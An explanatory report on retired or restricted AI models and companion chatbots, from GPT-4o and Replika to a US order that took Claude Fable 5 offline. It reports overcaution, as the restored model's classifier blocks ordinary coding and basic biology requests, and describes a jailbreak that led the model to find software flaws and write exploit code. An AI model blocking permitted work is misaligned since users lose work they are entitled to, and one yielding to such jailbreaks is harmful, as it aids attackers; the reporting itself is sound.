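Many protesters described GPT-4o's successors as cold. Users who spoke to Fortune partly blamed the safeguards in GPT-5.2, which screen for signs of health problems and discourage the kind of relationship these users had built. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested whether newer OpenAI models responded with less empathy.

The study used 14 scripted ten-turn conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. A clinical psychologist wrote the user's side. Three models each went through every script five times, producing 2,100 replies in total. A language model scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six measures. These are the average scores for the three measures most relevant here.

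| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy could easily be due to chance, but the other two differences probably could not. The newer models were better at noticing danger but more willing to give advice that should come from a professional. Keeman and Keeman considered the most serious safety finding to be the result from a script about a 17-year-old who disclosed self-harm. GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in its second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8. With five runs per model, the size of that gap is uncertain, but a failure so early in such a conversation is serious.

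Keeman and Keeman conclude that users had misdiagnosed their loss, but their data don't fully support this. They did not test GPT-5.2, the model most users had moved to. OpenAI retired o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, so it was no replacement, and GPT-5-mini was a small model that subscribers had little reason to choose. All three models they tested scored close to 9 for empathy, which left little room to detect a difference. The scoring tool belongs to a company that Michael Keeman founded, and nobody had yet validated it against human experts.

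Besides empathy in the clinical sense, protesters missed GPT-4o's writing style, a sense of trust and a shared history, none of which a fixed script can reproduce. The study is reasonable evidence against the claim that newer OpenAI models in general had lost the ability to respond kindly, but it does not show whether GPT-5.2 was a worse companion for people who had spent a year with GPT-4o.

Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o felt warmer because its replies varied more and people remember the best ones. This is a guess, since no users took part in the study. By their own scores, o4-mini's empathy varied more than GPT-4o's, but o4-mini had no comparable following, which they attribute to fewer people chatting with it.

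The results support only part of the safety case against GPT-4o. It was the worst of the three at detecting a crisis and the best at withholding unsafe advice. Keeman and Keeman write that when someone asked about stopping medication, it consistently referred them to a doctor. The Wan complaint alleges the opposite. Both accounts could be true, because ten scripted messages cannot show how a model behaves after weeks of conversation with someone who keeps returning to the same plan.

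### Where users went

The simplest way to keep using GPT-4o was through OpenAI's API. Anyone with a developer account could pay per message, and people who couldn't program could use a wrapper, a third-party chat app that passes their messages to the API. OpenAI had left GPT-4o available there, but the API version was not quite the same model.

VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model* gave the impression that API access would also end in February 2026, but OpenAI's January notice said there were no changes to the API "at this time". The two accounts differ because the API offered several versions of GPT-4o. One, chatgpt-4o-latest, followed the version in the ChatGPT app. OpenAI had announced its end in November 2025, so it had nothing new to say about that version in January. The others were dated snapshots, which do not change after release. These dates are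 from OpenAI's list and its November 2026 update.

| API version | Notice given | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
| Snapshot of May 2024 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| Snapshot of August 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| Snapshot of November 2024 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |

In mid-November 2026, developers could still use two versions of GPT-4o for about two more months. Some may be able to pay OpenAI for dedicated capacity after that. The last shutdown came with three months' notice, although OpenAI promises six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. There is no explanation for the shorter notice in OpenAI's list, and a developer on OpenAI's forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice".

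The API snapshots were a poor substitute for people attached to the model in the app. OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to release a dated snapshot with its newer improvements, but Wu found in August 2026 that it had never done so. After 17 February, the API offered only versions of GPT-4o from November 2024 or earlier, while most of the conversations people wanted to continue had been with later versions.

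Users could also try to rebuild a companion on another model by giving it the old name, instructions and extracts from past chats, or make smaller changes to a model's tone with OpenAI's style and warmth settings. Neither offered much permanence, because the newer models could be retired too. On 11 March, less than four weeks after retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, one of the two models it had presented as an improvement on GPT-4o. The version of GPT-5.1 that it recommended to developers as a replacement for chatgpt-4o-latest closed in July.

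There is no reliable count of the people who used wrappers, rebuilt a persona or moved to a rival. In Wu's data, 6,262 posts were mainly about petitions and other organised action, almost five times as many as were mainly about alternatives of any kind.

The organised #keep4o movement made three demands of OpenAI: access to GPT-4o in the app, publication of the weights for its text abilities, and a signed apology. If OpenAI had published the weights, it could not have withdrawn the model again. The movement also called on the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, to investigate OpenAI for deceiving subscribers. It threatened a worldwide cancellation strike if OpenAI did not give in by the end of 12 February. OpenAI removed the model the next day. The number of people who cancelled is unknown.

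### Why the retirement held

In Wu's data, protest posts reached their highest level around the February retirement, above the peak of August 2025. The comparison is imperfect because the hashtag was new in August and many of the complaints then were on Reddit. Still, it is hard to argue that OpenAI gave way in August because the protest was louder then.

A better explanation is that the retirement affected far fewer people. In August, OpenAI removed most users' default model overnight. By February, free users had been without GPT-4o for six months and most subscribers had moved on. The remaining users were unusually committed, but a boycott by them threatened much less revenue. Altman had also said in August that how long OpenAI supported the model would depend on usage, so the company could present the retirement as following its announced policy.

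The replacement was also better by then. GPT-5 had malfunctioned on its first day, and people who disliked it for practical reasons had joined those who missed a companion. OpenAI then had half a year to fix the faults and adjust the tone of its newer models. That probably satisfied many of the people who had wanted GPT-4o for work, leaving the campaign to those who would not accept any successor. OpenAI also gave notice, though it was short, so nobody opened the app to find a half-finished project unexpectedly running on a different model.

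The lawsuits may have made OpenAI less willing to bring GPT-4o back, since restoring a model under pressure while families were suing over it would have looked bad in court. But OpenAI kept selling GPT-4o through the API, so fear of liability cannot have been the only reason. API access may also have helped OpenAI avoid reversing the retirement, because the most determined users could keep using the model instead of appealing to Altman again.

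## Companion chatbots changed, closed or barred to minors

Some GPT-4o users came to treat a general-purpose assistant as a friend or partner. Companion apps sell that relationship. Replika, owned by the American company Luka, advertised a companion who was "always here to listen and talk", and subscribers could make it their friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. When a company changes or closes such an app, distress among its users is almost certain, so that distress is not enough to judge whether the decision was right. People may grieve because they have lost something good for them, because they had come to depend on something bad for them, or both.

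### What Italy ordered and what Replika removed

On 2 February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the developer of Replika, to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. The Garante gave its reasons in the order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023*. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender, so children could join, and the chatbot carried on even when users said they were underage. Journalists who tested the app had found it giving children wholly unsuitable replies. App stores rated Replika for people over 17, while Luka's terms allowed teenagers to use it from age 13 with a parent's permission. The Garante also thought that an app meant to affect people's moods carried extra risks for anyone who was emotionally vulnerable.

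The order applied only to Italy and did not require Luka to remove any feature. But a chatbot has to process what users type to answer them, so in practice Luka had to close the service there, and it blocked the app and website in Italy.

At about the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Subscribers had been able to flirt and exchange sexual messages with their companions, which now gave replies such as "Let's do something we're both comfortable with." *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes the removal as a response to the Italian order. But Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, told Reuters that neither Italy nor investors had influenced the decision and that she had wanted to set safety and ethical standards (Tong, 2023, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*). Vice had also recently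 reported complaints that some Replikas had become sexually aggressive (Business Insider, 2023), which is another possible cause.

The timing suggests that the Italian order probably played a part. But the order did not require Luka to change the app outside Italy, so the worldwide removal was the company's own choice.

One such customer was Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker who considered himself married to his Replika, Lily Rose. He told Tong that she had become "a shell of her former self", and that the worst part was having nobody to tell about his grief. Other users complained of being misled, and The Decoder's *replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats* reports that they collected Replika adverts promising sexual content as proof. Artem Rodichev, the company's former head of AI, said that Replika had emphasised such content once it saw that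 it sold subscriptions. Kuyda disputed this and described the adverts as a brief experiment. If Rodichev is right, subscribers had a fair complaint about losing what they had paid for, even if the role-play was doing them no good.

### Restored for older accounts

On 24 March 2023, about seven weeks after the removal, Kuyda announced that anyone who had signed up before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version. Newer customers did not get the option. Kuyda wrote that the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were." Tong's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* reports that Butterworth switched Lily Rose back at three in the morning and found the chatbot instantly sexual again.

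Luka publicly denied restoring erotic role-play. Business Insider corrected its story on 30 March after the company said it had only brought back "version history" and would not support erotic content. But the next day Luka wrote to the Garante that it had limited sexual conversations to users who were active on 1 February. The letter appears in a later decision, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025*. Together with Butterworth's account, the letter is good evidence that existing users did get the role-play back.

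Italian users faced a separate process. In June 2023, the Garante agreed to suspend its order if Luka met six conditions:

- show Italian users an updated privacy policy before they register
- put an age check on every registration page
- impose a waiting period, so that a rejected minor cannot simply enter a different birth date
- give users an easy way to see, correct or delete their data
- submit a plan for keeping out people under 18
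- submit a plan for letting users report inappropriate replies

None of the conditions addressed dependence among adults, although the original order had raised the risk to vulnerable people of any age. Luka also promised, beyond what the conditions required, that the Italian version would offer romantic but not sexual conversation. Its waiting period lasted 24 hours and relied on recognising the account or the browser, so a teenager could presumably wait a day or sign up elsewhere with a new address. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million for its earlier breaches and found that the current age checks were still deficient in several respects, according to *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot "Replika"*, a notice from the EDPB, which coordinates European data regulators.

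### Measuring the reaction to the Replika update

De Freitas and colleagues ran five studies of attachment to companion apps. The table gives effect sizes as *d*, the difference between two averages, divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Mourning is scored out of 100.

| Study | Sample | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 Replika users from Reddit | Rated eight relationships for support, satisfaction and closeness | Replika scored above a close friend and below a close family member |
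| 2 | 120 users from Replika's official channels | Imagined losing seven things, including a pet, a car and a favourite app | Mourning: Replika 64.0, pet 74.8 (*d* = 0.45), favourite brand 46.6 (*d* = 0.57) |
| 3 | 12,793 Reddit posts by 3,784 users | Compared posts before and after the February 2023 update | Negative share of daily posts rose by 11 percentage points, against a fall of 1 point in early 2022 (*d* = 1.84) |
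| 4 | 320 users of companion apps | Imagined an update that turned the companion cold or changed nothing, with or without an option to go back | Mourning after the cold update: 50.6 without the option, 39.0 with it (*d* = 0.44) |
| 5 | 302 users of companion apps | Imagined no change or one of two technical improvements | Mourning: no change 13.9, better language 21.4 (*d* = 0.36), companion also in love with hundreds of other users 40.0 (*d* = 1.01) |

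The first two studies show how attached Replika's keenest users were. People who join a forum about their companion are unlikely to be typical customers, and De Freitas and colleagues don't claim that they are. The abstract slightly overstates the first result. It says users felt closer to Replika than to their "best human friend", but the survey asked about "your close friend". In the second study, users expected to be about as disappointed by the loss of a favourite app as by the loss of Replika (75.4 and 74.9), but they expected to mourn Replika more, so they were describing something other than ordinary annoyance with a product.

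Only the third study measured reactions to the real update. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, and posts that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321. A word search for mental-health problems found 4 posts before the update and 63 after it, or 0.65% of the later posts. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. Posts that a program classed as joyful also increased, but many were jokes, fond memories or tips for getting round the filter.

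A program did most of the sorting, so the researchers checked some of its work by hand. Of 100 posts the program had labelled sad, 65 clearly expressed sadness and 60 linked it to changes in the user's Replika. Of 100 posts related to serious mental-health problems, 34 explicitly described such struggles and 32 blamed the changes. The update clearly upset many people who posted, but it is much less certain how many were seriously harmed, because unhappy users had more reason to post and nobody had measured their health beforehand. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that the study cannot establish causation.

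*Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review by relationship scientists, repeats the finding that negative posts stayed high for close to a month. The data stopped at the end of February, less than four weeks after the update, so negative posts could have stayed high for much longer, and the data cannot show whether the restoration in March helped.

The fourth study tested restoration in an imagined scenario. The option to go back reduced mourning after a cold update, but people who had it still scored 39.0 for mourning, against 16.2 for people with the same option whose companion had not changed. The option slightly raised mourning among people whose companion stayed the same, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change. In the fifth study, participants agreed that both updates made the app more capable, but they still mourned more than people whose companion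 had stayed the same. This may be why a better successor fails to console users.

Studies 4 and 5 randomly assigned people to scenarios, so they are good evidence that the imagined changes caused the higher scores. But none of the five studies measured whether users had been better or worse off with Replika before the update. The studies support a case for changing companions carefully, but they do not show that Luka should have kept erotic role-play.

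### Soulmate's complete shutdown

The developer of Soulmate, another companion app, shut it down altogether in 2023. Jaime Banks (2024), a communication researcher, asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most experienced it as a death, literal or metaphorical. A user named Mike told her he felt he was losing "the love of my life", according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* A few others were only disappointed, according to Syracuse University, where Banks works.

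Most of the users in Banks's study coped by recording their companion's personality so that they could recreate it on another platform. Many planned this with the companion while it was still running. No rule forbade the move, so it was substitution rather than evasion. According to Lai's summary of Banks's interviews, users who thought of the companion as an idea or a set of data could imagine it "reincarnated" elsewhere, while those who thought it existed only inside Soulmate grieved a final death. This pattern helps to explain who tried to recreate their companion.

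Banks's study describes what the loss meant to users. It had no comparison group and did not follow users over the following months, so it cannot show whether the rebuilt companions satisfied them or whether they would have been better off without a companion. Banks argues that people who lose a companion need sympathy and that designers should plan for the end of a service. Both recommendations hold whether or not the attachment was healthy, because someone leaving a harmful relationship may need as much support as someone leaving a good one.

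### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets people talk to characters that its users have created, and De Freitas and colleagues put its active users at 28 million in 2024. In late October 2025, after lawsuits from bereaved families and questions from regulators, the company announced that people under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. It first limited them to two hours a day, then lowered the limit as the date approached. Adults kept full access.

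Unlike Luka in 2023, Character.AI gave notice and offered substitutes. Teenagers would still be able to make videos, stories and streams with its characters, but could no longer have the private, unscripted conversations that an attached user would miss. To decide who was under 18, the company combined its own age-estimation system with outside verification services. Such a system can lock out an adult who seems young or admit a teenager who seems older.

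*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a paper on how companion services should end, calls Character.AI's ban "much-needed" but reports that several users described it as "absolute hell". It criticizes how the company carried out the ban, arguing that even a justified withdrawal can add to the distress it is meant to reduce if users get no help from the company through the transition. A phase-out of about four weeks may have been too short for a teenager who talked to a character every night, but a longer one would have kept minors exposed to whatever risk justified the ban.

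The complaints are consistent with either view of the relationship, since a teenager might call the ban hell after losing a valued source of comfort or after becoming unable to stop. The objection that adults may choose their own attachments has less force for minors. In a related point about Replika, the Garante had noted that children cannot enter into a contract for such a service under Italian law.

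Whether the ban protected teenagers also depends on what they did next. Some may have stopped using companion chatbots, while others may have joined an app with weaker safeguards or stayed on Character.AI by passing as adults. The quoted complaints are too few to show how many did each. A drop in accounts marked as under 18 would not show this either, because the count would fall whether teenagers left or passed as adults.

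### China's rules and the end of custom agents

In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government departments issued rules, effective 15 July, on AI services that interact like humans. According to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), the rules ban services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships". On 15 July, two of the country's largest technology companies ended custom agents in their general-purpose chat apps. Users had given these chatbots a background, a personality and a voice, often borrowed from a celebrity, a game character or someone they had known.

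Alibaba closed the feature in its Qwen app immediately. ByteDance gave users of its Doubao app three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, before permanently deleting the characters on 15 October. The number of people affected is unclear. Doubao had 382 million monthly users by June, but the last published count of its agents, more than 8 million, dates from May 2024.

Both companies seem to have removed more than the rules required. The wording reported by Sixth Tone concerns a service's effect on its users, and some custom agents had little to do with companionship. A user in Tianjin, for example, had built hers to develop plots and dialogue for her own stories. ByteDance also invited people to bring their characters to Maoxiang, which would make no sense if it believed the rules banned all custom characters. The companies probably closed the feature because that was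 easier than working out which of several million agents encouraged dependence.

In *After the lights go out*, Ling and Zou (2026) studied how users of the social network Weibo reacted to Doubao's announcement. They collected 5,372 relevant posts from 1,033 accounts between 15 June and 26 July, and followed the 114 accounts that posted both before and after the closure. The table shows how often those 114 accounts discussed five responses. A post could count in more than one row.

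| Response discussed | 4–14 July (1,719 posts) | 15–26 July (1,779 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Saving chats or settings | 350 (20.4%) | 290 (16.3%) |
| Moving the character to another service | 228 (13.3%) | 199 (11.2%) |
| Rebuilding the character | 68 (4.0%) | 45 (2.5%) |
| Using another AI service as a substitute | 27 (1.6%) | 16 (0.9%) |
| Continuing to use an agent | 5 (0.3%) | 13 (0.7%) |

Users wrote far more about keeping a particular character than about finding another AI that would do the same job. This is probably partly because ByteDance told people they could save and transfer their agents. But accounts that had used more language of companionship or farewell before the closure also wrote more about rebuilding afterwards. The odds that a later post discussed rebuilding were about 51% higher for every extra ten percentage points of such language in an account's earlier posts, after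 allowing for how often the account had already discussed rebuilding. The corresponding increase for saving records was about 15%.

These are counts of posts, including proposals, reposts and news items, so they do not show how many people actually moved. The 114 accounts were also much more active, averaging 15 posts each in the period before the closure, compared with fewer than two for accounts that did not post again after it.

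Sixth Tone's interviews suggest that moving to other platforms often went badly. The writer from Tianjin gave up on Maoxiang because of the adverts and because her characters slipped out of role too easily. In August she joined a protest on the social network Xiaohongshu. A postgraduate named Li, who had talked to a character called Scaramouche for more than five hours a day, tried several other platforms and found every copy of the character disappointing. She credited the original with pulling her out of self-doubt.

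Another user, surnamed Chen, had modelled her agent on a former boyfriend and exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. She said the chats had become an addiction and made her cling to the past. When Doubao ended the service, she was overcome with grief, joined a group campaigning for users' rights and paid to build a replacement elsewhere. Her account is the clearest case of someone grieving the loss of an agent when her dependence on it was already harmful. She did want the product back, but anyone who counted only her protest would have mistaken her for a satisfied customer.

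Chinese researchers disagree about the remedy. Li Zhengxin of Tsinghua University told Sixth Tone that a companion that always says what the user wants to hear may leave people less able to accept disagreement from others, and lonelier in the end. Chen Yu, a doctoral student at Fudan University who studies AI companionship, favoured better regulation of platforms over outright bans, with ways for users to mourn, save their memories and transfer characters. These positions are partly compatible, because a regulator could require companies to reduce dependence while giving existing users a gradual way out.

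### Telling a real loss from a harmful dependence

For *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) screened 977 papers and found 14 suitable studies of people whose AI companions had changed or disappeared. Users in these studies often described separation distress, symptoms of depression and isolation. Seven of the studies were qualitative, three used mixed methods, three were descriptive surveys or counts, and one was a comparison without random assignment. The reviewers conclude that the disruptions are associated with distress, but caution that the evidence does not establish dependence on an AI companion as a clinical disorder.

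De Freitas and colleagues cite one study in which using companion chatbots reduced loneliness, and another in which Replika users reported fewer suicidal thoughts. They consider most of the research on dependence anecdotal, because lonely or troubled people may be more likely to choose such an app. This is a fair reason not to blame the app for every user's difficulties, but a companion could still relieve loneliness in the short term and make other relationships harder over several years.

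A survey taken in the first week after a companion chatbot is removed would probably find distress whether users' dependence on it had been harmful or it had been of real value to them. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who kept access, measuring loneliness, mental health and time spent with others as well as grief. If those who lost the companion recovered and ended up better off than the comparison group, that would be strong evidence that their dependence had been harmful. If they remained worse off, they would have lost something of real value.

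Two of the withdrawals created groups that could be compared in this way. From late March 2023, Replika users who had joined just before 1 February could go back to the old version, but those who had joined just after could not. The two groups were probably similar, but they had known their companions for only a few weeks, so researchers would learn little about long attachments from comparing them. Character.AI's age limit separated 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds, some of whom had used the app for years. That comparison would be more informative, provided researchers could verify ages independently and find the 17-year-olds who had passed as adults.

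## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline, June 2026

In 2023, Luka changed Replika for users everywhere after an order that applied only to Italy. Anthropic also went further than ordered in June 2026, when it shut down Claude Fable 5 for everyone after a US order barred foreigners from using the model. But according to one US official, the government had wanted a complete shutdown.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software before attackers can use them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting such flaws than any other model and all but the most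 skilled human experts. If Fable 5's safeguards failed badly enough, anyone could use those abilities.

### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and resells its models. In the days after the launch, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws, which its safeguards should have prevented. Amazon told Anthropic. Accounts of what happened next, up to the evening of 12 June, come mostly from unnamed sources.

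*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two sources familiar with Amazon who said its chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about another subject. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

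The claim that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act comes from unnamed sources close to the company. One told Axios that officials phoned at 1 pm Eastern time on Friday and demanded that Anthropic take both models down within 90 minutes because of an unexplained "national security threat". In Herrera and Nolan's account, Anthropic could either fix the jailbreak or remove the models. Anthropic would have had little real choice, because security experts expected a fix of this kind to take weeks, according to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times.

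An unnamed official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5. The two sides disagree about whether the demand came as a surprise, though there may well have been both a long argument and a short deadline. If the deadline expired at 2:30 pm, the government waited nearly three hours before sending the order.

The order itself is better documented, because Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog noted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export rules treat giving a foreigner access inside the country as an export,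 so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and by about 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone.

An unnamed US official's account of two phone calls, in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), suggests that the government intended a complete shutdown, rather than Anthropic being overly cautious. Lutnick, at President Trump's direction, called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to warn him that the letter was coming. Amodei called back that night, having realised that the letter would force the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, the rule about foreigners was a way to get a complete shutdown under a law that controls exports.

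Anthropic had some reason to be surprised. Its statement of 12 June said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, for thousands of hours in total. People close to the matter told the Financial Times that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested and approved the model. A source close to the company made a weaker claim to Axios, that Anthropic had given notice of the launch several times and the government had not objected. The weaker claim is easier to accept, because there was no formal approval for Fable 5 to gain or lose. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) explained that developers would submit models for vetting voluntarily under the president's executive order of 2 June.

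### The government's reasons

Lutnick warned in the letter that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, Kim Minpyo (2026) reports in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, citing Reuters.

In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told them, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of letting the model spread, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body, as the office that makes such assessments. He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said other departments had not formally reviewed the order and that the rules did not require them to. This is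 the most direct explanation from a named official, but the answers S&P Global reported did not describe what the evaluation found.

Anonymous officials also blamed Anthropic's behaviour. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness", and said the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access instead of dismissing the jailbreak. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials accused the company of failing to honour the executive order, although that order made cooperation voluntary.

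Part of the government seems to have wanted controls before anyone reported a jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post account of a dispute over Mythos. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would receive the model. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's report may have triggered a decision that had other causes, and better safeguards on Fable 5 would have addressed only some of them.

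A more serious allegation remains unconfirmed. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) relayed another publication's report that the government suspected Chinese access to Mythos. That publication could not determine what evidence the government had. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised the matter with the company.

Anthropic was also suing the government over the supply-chain blacklisting that followed its dispute with the Pentagon about surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", and when the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models. Officials said the June order was unrelated, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events since had shown he was right to throw the company out.

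The evidence that the order was retaliation is circumstantial, and some evidence suggests it was not. US officials and company executives told the Financial Times that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's most advanced models, and the reported terms for lifting the order included nothing about weapons or surveillance.

### What the jailbreak showed

According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the far less capable Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration code.

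Some outsiders agreed that the finding was minor. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of question that software defenders normally ask. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls. Fortune (2026) counted about 100 signatories on 15 June, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) counted nearly 150 the next day. The signatories made the same comparison with rival and weaker models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models*. The number of signatures is weaker evidence that the finding was minor than Moussouris's opinion, because people could sign without having read Amazon's report.

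Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the answers in the report gave an attacker little beyond what other models would provide, but they don't show what else the technique might have unlocked. Haiku 4.5 can match Fable 5 on an easy task even though it has no Mythos-level abilities for a jailbreak to unlock. An administration official made a related point to Axios, saying that rival models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. By that reasoning, the government could consistently restrict Fable 5 and leave GPT-5.5 on sale, even if both gave the same answers to Amazon's prompts.

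To settle the question, testers would have had to try the technique on tasks that only a Mythos-class model could complete. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to that class, but the tests the company described covered only the flaws in Amazon's report.

CAISI was well placed to run that test, but the public has learned its conclusions secondhand. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first round of changes inadequate and had asked for more. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a gap that testers want closed. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* mentions reports that, days after the executive order, officials had told CAISI to stop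 publishing its evaluations of AI models, which would explain why the public had to rely on a company with a stake in the results and an anonymous official.

### How Anthropic got the models back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think no developer knows how to build such safeguards, and Anthropic had said at the launch that it could not promise them. According to Axios's reconstruction, Anthropic kept making fixes and agency heads approved them one by one.

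Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, although it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the organisations in a statement to Fortune (2026) as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". This sequence makes sense if the government was mainly worried about who had access. It could vet a short list of organisations but not the public, so Fable 5's return depended on the safeguards.

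Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, and later to the cloud companies that resell it.

The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks users' requests and the model's answers and blocks anything that looks harmful. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it doesn't show how well Fable 5 would resist a new one. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic notifies the user.

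The new classifier also wrongly flagged ordinary coding and debugging requests more often, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. Anthropic had already set its classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous. It had made this safety margin unusually wide for Fable 5, and users had complained about it before the order. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the restored model worse, with basic biology questions blocked and coding more restricted.

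Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- to give it earlier access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release
- to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let it test the new safeguards built in response
- to set up teams and provide computing power for joint research
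- to work towards a shared voluntary standard for all leading developers

Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had been working with US government testers for almost two years. But the commitments were less voluntary than they appear. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to meet its obligations or circumstances changed. The order covered two models, but it also gave the government influence over future ones. In the letter lifting the controls, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable and future models".

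### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that the dispute had been hard to resolve because the industry had no agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. The company began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale's first version scores a jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
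|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker, widely available models can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack it helps with | It works only for narrow targets | The same technique works for many targets or methods |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort an attack would still take | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
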